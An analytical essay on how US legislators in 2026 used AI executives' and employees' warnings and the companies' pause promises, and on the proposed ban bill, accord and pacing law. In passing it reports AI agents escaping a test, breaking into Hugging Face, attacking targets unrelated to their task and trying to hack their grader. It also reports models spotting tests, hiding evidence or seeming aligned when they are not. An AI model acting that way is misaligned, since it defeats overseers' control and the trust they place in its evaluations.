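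The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an organisation that shares the sponsors' fears, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much milder bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Casar rejects that approach, saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

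### What the three companies promised

Sanders (2026) had already quoted a promise from each company in an August 10 letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He told them to "stand by your words" and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. The letter includes most of the conditions attached to the promises, while the September announcement gives only a general statement that the companies would stop if they could no longer operate their technology safely.

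Meta's promise is the clearest and the narrowest. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta describes. If it would only make an attack much easier, Meta promises not to release it but may continue to develop it. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

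If a model crossed the threshold, Meta would pause work on it and look for any remaining barrier to a catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new attack scenario to the framework and test the model again, so the pause would not necessarily last. If it found none, work would stay paused until the model had adequate safeguards. Meta's own managers would make these judgements. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, calls the commitment "very high-level" and the threshold for cyberattacks very high.

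Meta has since rewritten the document as its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is stricter in two ways. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to an attack to meet a threshold, and the framework also covers loss of control. But in the sentence that Sanders quoted, Meta no longer says it will "stop development", only that it will carry out the measures in its table of thresholds. Elsewhere Meta writes that it would develop a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which still implies waiting, though less directly. The framework opens with Meta's aim to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", which the bill would make a crime.

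OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of a model that reached a critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place, according to Sanders's letter. OpenAI defines a critical capability as one that creates "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model with such a capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. Under an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI would similarly continue developing only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards.

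The article's headline refers to an exception that Sanders did not mention, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival laboratory releases a high-risk system. The exception is understandable for a company that fears losing business to a reckless competitor, but it lets the least careful laboratory weaken the others' promises.

Anthropic made the first of the three promises in 2023, when it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The "and/or" meant the company could continue to train a more powerful model as long as it delayed the release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a change that California's SB 53 allows.

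Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause six months before Sanders told Amodei in August to stand by his words. Neither the letter nor the September announcement mentions this, although it would have helped Sanders's case. Anthropic had presented itself as the most careful of the large AI companies, and if even it can cancel such a promise, the public has little reason to rely on the other companies' promises.

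### Whether the moment had come

Sanders wrote that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold". In July the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models, so the ban's sponsors could now cite incidents as well as executives' warnings. Sanders also cited researchers' use of AI to create new viruses and the CIA director's remark that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". This is reasonable evidence of danger, but each company had promised to act on its own definition of a critical threshold.

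OpenAI came closest to meeting its definition. In early August it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical abilities in cyberattack, according to 鲍 in *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI had promised to halt development, not just slow a release, if a model crossed that threshold, and a cautious company would assume the threshold had been crossed if it could not rule that out. It released Astra about a month later. Further tests may have reassured it, or it may have added enough safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether the test results and safeguards were sufficient.

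Meta's 2025 promise to pause had probably not been triggered. Its framework at the time did not cover loss of control, and a break-in would trigger the promise only if the model could defeat a well-protected corporate network from start to finish and Meta could find no way to prevent it. Common Dreams reported that Meta's model got out after a contractor mistakenly gave it access to the open internet, so the incident reflects the contractor's error more than the model's abilities.

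Anthropic's old promise to pause depended on whether its safety procedures had kept up with its models. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had failed for months to detect its models' attacks, which suggests that the procedures had not kept up. Anthropic answered that better monitoring and more research could overcome such risks. But the company had already dropped the promise, so it was no longer committed to pausing if its procedures fell behind.

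Sanders accused all three companies of betraying their commitments. The accusation is plausible but hard to prove against OpenAI, and weak against Meta. Anthropic's conduct was closer to cancelling its promise than to breaking it, though voters may not consider that much better.

### Why a promise is different from a prediction

If unemployment is still low in 2030, Amodei's forecast will have been wrong, but he will not have broken a promise. A legislator who quotes the forecast has to persuade people that Amodei knows what is coming. When a legislator quotes a company's promise instead, it is enough to show what the company said and what it did, which people can judge without knowing anything about AI.

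The theatre objection also does not work against a promise. A warning issued for publicity is poor evidence of danger. But if a company makes a safety promise for publicity, nobody should rely on it, so a critic who calls the promise cynical strengthens Sanders's case for a law.

These promises are weak because they are conditional. A company can keep its promise without pausing if it decides that the condition has not been met, or it can change the promise beforehand. Breaking the promise would show only that the company is unreliable. Sanders also needs evidence that AI is dangerous to justify a pause, which is why the incidents mattered so much to his argument.

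His bill also goes well beyond holding the companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI promised to stop work on a particular model if tests showed it was too dangerous. The bill would pause work on every system above a certain size, whatever the tests showed, and would permanently ban a technology that none of the three companies had promised to give up. A law that only enforced the promises would let outside testers decide whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold, and would forbid the company to raise the threshold afterwards. Such a law would be much weaker than the bill, but harder for the companies to oppose.

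Congress could also have asked the companies about their promises directly. On the day of Sanders's letter, Casar and 18 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Ro Khanna, who had not wanted a data center moratorium, signed too. In their letter, they mention AI executives' predictions of unemployment not seen since the Great Depression, but they rely mainly on the break-ins and ask what caused them and whether the companies were negligent. Sworn testimony is worth more on these questions of fact than on forecasts. A hearing could also have established whether any model had reached a critical threshold. A month later, Common Dreams quoted a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months.

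### A scientist's bunker

Legislators also quote AI executives' current and former employees. On June 25, 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat at the House hearing on China where Jack Clark testified, put up a poster about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. He said Sutskever had reportedly wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI" (transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). "Rather than building bunkers, however, we should be building safer AI," he added. Krishnamoorthi was preparing an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

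Sutskever seems to have made the remark to colleagues, so it is hard to dismiss as advertising. But it reached Congress as hearsay, and he may have been joking. It is also unclear from the quotation whether he wanted protection from the AI itself or from people who might fight over it.

Within minutes, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, credited Krishnamoorthi with pointing out that "the architects of these systems are purchasing remote bunkers", although the original story was that one man reportedly wanted to build one. Beall wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI for loss of control, which is a sensible proposal even without the claim about bunkers.

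Zvi Mowshowitz agreed on his blog, thezvi, that Krishnamoorthi's requirements for AGI were common sense, but wrote that nobody knows how to make AGI share human values or obey human laws. If he is right, a law requiring both before release would effectively ban AGI, though Krishnamoorthi did not describe his requirements as a ban.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on the first and largest stage of training models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread quoted by Queally (2026). He added that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anticipating the objection that such warnings are theatre, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." In his experience, executives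 and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks said developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing against less responsible companies.

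Common Dreams reported that within a day, Sanders had responded that even AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to hold hearings and pass the bill. Sanders's summary is accurate, and milder than what Coxon had written. He was less careful in his next sentence, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence," because he had announced the legislation before Coxon resigned.

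Marks did not say that he wanted a law like this, but his explanation supports the bill better than Hubinger's number does. A 10 percent chance of extinction is a reason to do something, but not a reason for any particular law. If companies continue because they fear worse ones will overtake them, a law that stops them all at once addresses the cause, at least within the United States.

Fortune reported that several other employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and said that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". These employees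 supported the measure Sanders was proposing, unlike the executives he had quoted to argue for a halt to data centers.

The largest group of employees wanted the United States to support an international effort to pace AI development. In August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) counted more than 1,200 of them at leading AI companies. In his letter, Sanders cited a warning from their campaign and accurately wrote that they had called on "the international community" to create a pause button, but he then asked three American companies to pause by themselves.

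### Do employees escape the theatre objection?

An executive who says that his product could end the world may attract investors and can hope for rules that suit his company, while an engineer who says the same gets no licence and sells nothing. Coxon gave up his job, and Cerón Uribe and Scholz publicly supported a bill that could close down their own projects, so their positions are closer to genuine statements against interest than most of what their chief executives say.

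Hubinger and Marks are a harder case, because a critic can say that frightened employees make Anthropic's technology seem powerful and its staff conscientious. The companies reported break-ins by their software while seeking investors at valuations approaching a trillion dollars, and an article in Common Dreams applied the same suspicion to those reports: "A rogue agent doubles as a press release." This argument is not very convincing, because Hugging Face was a real victim, and a company that admits its software broke into someone else's computers invites lawsuits and gives its customers a reason to worry about their own systems.

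Even sincere employees can mislead legislators, because the most frightened ones are the most likely to speak. If only 2 percent of a company's 4,000 employees expect a catastrophe, a senator still has 80 people to quote and may never hear from the other 3,920. Researchers who fear AI may also be more likely to take safety jobs. Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe would be much more convincing if a survey supported it, and only the executives could confirm his account of what they admit in private.

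Employees' statements can also persuade people who think they are false that the government should intervene. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the writer Cal Newport argues for government intervention and says that the Anthropic employees' statements were his "last straw". He did not believe their forecast, but he concluded that people who thought they might be risking a "digital holocaust" and carried on anyway were "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". He used their words as evidence about the employees themselves, much as Sanders uses a company's promise as evidence about the company.

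Sanders relied less on executives when he chose speakers for other senators. He held a private briefing on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums had asked executives what rules they could accept. Cotra was probably the most useful of the three to a sceptical senator, because she could describe a break-in that had already happened.

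### Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two former OpenAI employees who wrote to Newsom in 2024, testified on September 30, 2026, to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. His job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, and he now runs a small research non-profit. He told the senators that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly to speak freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

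He was most worried that AI companies would hand AI research over to their machines, and guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of this by the end of 2028. People would then rely on the AI to explain what it was doing, and would become worse at noticing when it pursued its own goals. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes as it works. A model that is better than people at hacking may be able to hide the evidence.

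Kokotajlo left OpenAI more than two years before the hearing, so his inside knowledge was out of date. He made up for this by quoting Dan Selsam, a current OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable. Selsam had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and had predicted that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". The first statement is more useful to a senator because it describes Selsam's own daily work, while the second is a forecast, like Kokotajlo's.

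His two recommendations were more modest than the Sanders-Casar bill. He wanted companies to be much more open about incidents. He complained that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way. Cutting that to 10 percent would leave the research with a fifth of its current computing power and free the rest for customers and safety work. A viewer commenting on the testimony wrote that Hawley wanted clearer legal liability for AI companies, the remedy he had favoured in 2023, and that Kokotajlo thought it necessary but not enough.

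Kokotajlo also proposed a way to test whether executives mean what they say. Earlier that month, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down and that the government should intervene. If the companies really did slow down, he said, people would see slower progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and could tell that the talk was not "regulatory capture or safetywashing".

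This is a better test than guessing an executive's motives, but it is not conclusive. Progress might slow because the research became harder, and two leading companies might willingly slow down together if the rules also kept their rivals from catching up. Outsiders would also need figures that only the companies have, so the test depends on the openness that Kokotajlo asked for first.

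## The executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026 and Washington's answer

Sanders had spent much of 2026 arguing that the executives' warnings were a reason to slow AI down. On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the aim but not Sanders's methods. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman and Musk responded favourably within days. President Trump denounced a "sick conspiracy", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that executives who wanted regulation should slow down themselves.

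### What Amodei wanted, and from whom

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

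That forecast can be checked between March and September 2027. Like his jobs forecast, it is about what "could" happen, and he gave no calculation to support it. The break-in is much better evidence because it happened and METR investigated it from outside the company.

Tom's Guide's *No action is too extreme* quotes Amodei writing in January that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he evidently thought he had that evidence. People who say in advance what would change their minds are more believable than people who are always alarmed, although Amodei himself would decide when the evidence was strong enough.

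Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thought they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. The argument about timing is sensible, but a sceptic will also notice that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, when he saw no use for a pause, and ahead of it by 2026.

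His plan had three steps, and each needed different people to act:

1. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
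2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that anyone kept to it.

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He probably had antitrust law in mind, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be sued if they privately agreed to hold back their next models, so they could not safely carry out the most important part of the plan by themselves.

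Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders would confirm they had. He did not mean halting training or technical progress. He told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). A senator could quote that remark accurately to argue for a data center moratorium and still mislead people about what Amodei supports.

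### What the other executives asked for

Musk responded on X with "Dario is right", then repeated that he considers artificial general intelligence a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing its development of AI. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) includes both responses and the full text of Amodei's essay.

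News reports soon treated the three men's statements as a single request. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, described them all as seeking greater government oversight. But "Dario is right" leaves open whether Musk would let evaluators work inside xAI, and a chief executive who tells his staff that they may slow down is not asking for a law. A legislator can fairly say that all three thought AI was moving too fast, but should attribute the three-step plan only to Amodei.

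On September 23, the day Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, Barrett reported. Governments could negotiate the last of Amodei's steps at the UN, but the UN cannot make American companies slow down if the United States refuses. Within about a week, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

In the middle of the year, AI executives had made a much narrower joint appeal to Congress, about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that screen these orders check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous germ, and often who the customer is, before they ship the DNA. Altman warned Congress of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", Tom's Guide reported. If AI makes the knowledge easier to get, it makes sense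 to guard the materials more closely.

Legislators can use this warning more easily than a call for a slowdown. It identifies a danger, a point at which somebody could stop it, and a duty that can be described on one page. Members of Congress can also support it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But it is weak as a statement against interest, because the duty would fall on the companies that make DNA and cost the AI companies almost nothing.

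Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, blamed chatbots for contributing to teenage suicides. Like Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023, he objected to Section 230 as a shield for AI companies, complaining that it "basically says they're not responsible".

Specific requests can still fail in Congress. The Associated Press reported in mid-September that members of both parties wanted more safeguards, but "even narrow attempts at regulation have fallen apart". A bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties.

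### From "a sick conspiracy" to a signed accord

Trump replied on September 14 in a series of Truth Social posts. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that "the U.S.A. has that in spades!" He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers". In another post he told people not to "kill the Golden Goose".

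Trump's answer contains an argument as well as abuse. If existing law already lets the government restrain a reckless company, new rules might reduce the United States' lead and add little safety. But criminal law mostly punishes harm after it is done, while Amodei wanted outsiders to examine a model before it could do any. Trump's explanation of his opponents' motives is weaker. He wrote that the "only reason" for the attack on AI was that America was winning, but some of the people he was answering run the winning companies and would lose money from a slowdown before anyone else did.

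Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump met at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Their six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

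The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other people's systems. Self-policing fails when executives dismiss such warnings, and the outside evaluators would help only if they could publish their findings or the government acted on them.

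Still, the use of outside evaluators resembles the first step of the plan Amodei had published 17 days earlier. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Doing so would follow Wiener's method in California.

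Nothing in the published terms would slow anyone down. Basu summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". On the same day Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. He also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new name into law. If Congress agreed, a bill to ban superintelligence would appear from its title to ban all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

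### Bessent's challenge and Congress's doubts

Bessent put the administration's case more calmly in an interview with Axios published on October 3. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership." He thought the people at the laboratories had to take responsibility for the risks. He replied, "Well, then they should slow down," when the interviewer asked about executives who called for regulation.

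The charge that the executives offered no solutions is unfair to Amodei, who had published a plan three weeks earlier, but it is a reasonable response to a post that says only "Dario is right". The advice to slow down is better than it sounds, because it asks executives to give something up for what they say they believe. But Bessent also said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," and claimed that Chinese models could be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones and came without guardrails. If he is right about China, the most careful American companies would help both their Chinese competitors and their least careful American ones by taking his advice.

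Administration officials were preparing for accidents of the kind Amodei described, even while the president was calling such warnings a hoax. Bessent had talked with China's vice premier in September about rogue AI agents and the risk that terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Axios reported that the United States planned to propose a system for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

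Congress's response divided mostly along party lines. The Associated Press described House Speaker Mike Johnson as largely deferring to the White House and Vice President Vance as cautious. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Sanders arranged his briefing for senators. There were exceptions. Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI based on the break-in rather than an executive's forecast, and Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon were both due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington.

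Some of the members who spoke to the Associated Press were more sceptical that Congress would act than that AI was dangerous. Mark Warner, the Democrat who wanted employers to report AI layoffs, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Senator Jon Ossoff, who had asked Altman in 2023 which models should need a licence, was now running for re-election in Georgia. He told a rally that he dreaded "the crushing weakness of our politics against the massive stakes of our times".

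Their pessimism has some basis. In 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, and little followed. A more alarming quotation does little to solve this problem, because Scott could believe every word of Amodei's essay and still expect nothing to pass.

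### Distrusting the speakers and acting anyway

Others wanted action but did not want to follow Amodei. Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, agreed with him that competition for money makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to go public, and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. He asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection because it would bring in outside evaluators and governments, but the White House accord two weeks later meets it much less well.

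In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), published in the liberal magazine The American Prospect, Whitney Curry Wimbish and David Dayen suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending their investors' money so quickly. A company in that position would like to spend less, but only if its rivals did the same. Wimbish and Dayen thought the government should use existing laws instead of panicking. Trump also said that the government already had the powers it needed, but he was arguing against restrictions.

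Their suspicion is hard to test, because a sincere executive who fears losing to reckless rivals would also ask for a slowdown that binds everyone. The details of the request help a little. Delaying a training run saves money, so it fits either motive, but letting outsiders work inside the company and report its accidents saves nothing and could be embarrassing. Anthropic promised to take only this second step regardless of what its rivals did. Karpf also noted that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row, which makes desperation for cash a less likely motive for it than for OpenAI.

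Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Anthropic's leaked share prospectus gave critics another quotation. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have every reason to list even unlikely disasters. Because the warning protects the company, it is a poor example of either marketing or a statement against interest, though a politician may be tempted to present it as a confession.

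By late October, some people in Washington wanted the executives to be quiet. Axios's *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) cited sources close to the White House and Congress who said AI's leaders were becoming a political liability. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026), even officials and lawmakers who favoured AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products … safely", as other industries' chiefs do. They complained that talk of conscious machines and global catastrophe was turning a complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic".

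This argument has some merit, because a legislator who wants a modest rule on testing has a harder time winning support when the public is talking about the end of the world. Colleagues will think the rule is either an overreaction or far too weak. But executives in other industries are not always a good model, as the tobacco companies' silence about cancer showed. If Amodei and Altman stopped warning about AI, Congress would still have to decide what to do about the dangers, but would know less about them.

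### The law Anthropic proposed

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which gave an early outline of a federal law. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement and broader limits on the pace of progress.

The speed limit is the most original of these proposals. A company with a new frontier model (one of the most capable available) would have to wait before using it to build the next one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The wait is meant to keep companies from replacing models faster than anyone can examine them. If each model helped build its successor in half the time, the gap between models would shrink from six months to three, then to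 six weeks, then to three weeks. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however capable the models became.

The rule would be simpler to check than a ban on superintelligence, because a regulator would only need to know when the company finished a model and when it started using that model for research. A company could still try to evade the rule by calling an improved model an update to the old one. The law would therefore have to define "new model", and the companies know more than any legislator about how to write a definition that favors them.

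Congress was divided in 2025 over whether a federal AI law should override state laws, and any new federal law raises the same question. Amodei was then willing to let a federal standard eventually replace the states' transparency laws. He now writes that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it, at least for the most advanced models, but would give Congress more room to override the states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and child safety.

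The word "most" matters because a company can support states' rights in general and still want Congress to override the one state law it dislikes. The position is still a real concession. Companies usually accept federal rules in exchange for relief from fifty sets of state ones, and OpenAI asked Newsom for harmonised rules in 2025. Amodei offered to accept federal rules while largely giving up that relief.

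Amodei made a similar concession about lawsuits. He wrote that complying with an AI safety law should not be enough to shield a company from liability, and that a company should pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Hawley had asked for something close to this in 2023. They still differ, because Amodei does not think liability is enough without regulation. But Amodei wants to keep both the lawsuits and the state laws, which should be awkward for a senator who suspects his company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture.

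Amodei's text was still an outline when Congress entered its final weeks. It contains far more than the legislators who quoted him in 2025 had, but someone in Congress would have to turn it into a bill and win enough votes to pass it.

### Why not slow down alone?

Bessent's remark sharpened the old question of why Amodei's company keeps advancing AI if he believes the technology is advancing too fast to control.

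The usual answer to calls for a slowdown is that others would carry on. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, wrote in May that it would probably be good to "elegantly slow" the technology, if people could, to give themselves more time. Without a coordinated global slowdown, he added, the world would get powerful technology developed at breakneck speed (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). Amodei had argued in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop (Amodei).

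In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed that careful companies could build it safely. He added in brackets, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

That is a new promise to stop, made nine months after Anthropic dropped its old one. It is weaker because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas outsiders could at least argue about whether the old promise applied. Sanders could hardly hold the leaders to it, since nobody outside the company can show that they have changed their minds.

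Amodei's positive case for continuing to build AI rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a successful company's good safety practices, partly because they want to hire the same people. He said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon become much more interested in it. A company that stopped building AI would lose this influence.

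Amodei admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example, and that Anthropic's example is still "woefully inadequate". He added that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker there. His argument therefore supports Anthropic staying in business more strongly than it supports Anthropic keeping the lead.

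The argument about rivals has a similar limit, because it justifies refusing to stop much better than refusing to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it shut down tomorrow, the world might get the next dangerous model three months later than it otherwise would, from a company that Anthropic trusts less. If it instead delayed its work by six weeks, which is less than its lead, everyone would gain six weeks and Anthropic would still be ahead. Everyone might even gain more than six weeks, because the rivals are hurrying partly to catch Anthropic.

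Bessent had said that a worried company could slow down without waiting for a law, and by the end of November Anthropic had done roughly that. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported the delay for Axios, and Parekh gives the details. Anthropic put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wrote that the company had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

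Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait also suggests how little a company will do alone. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. He can reasonably say that competition keeps Anthropic from waiting longer, and that this is why he wants a law. A critic can reply that he chose a delay short enough to do Anthropic almost no harm.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and the price had dipped below that the week before. On the morning of the announcement, it rose about 8 percent to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else. But if they had expected the slowdown to hurt the company badly, the price should have fallen. The delay was a real action by a company that says it is worried, though so far it does not look like a large sacrifice.

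A six-week delay in training at Anthropic is a first, partial answer to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had told the Senate to look for slower progress towards automated AI research. Evaluators inside the company can confirm the delay, but they would also have to check that Anthropic did not use its existing models to speed up the research during those six weeks.

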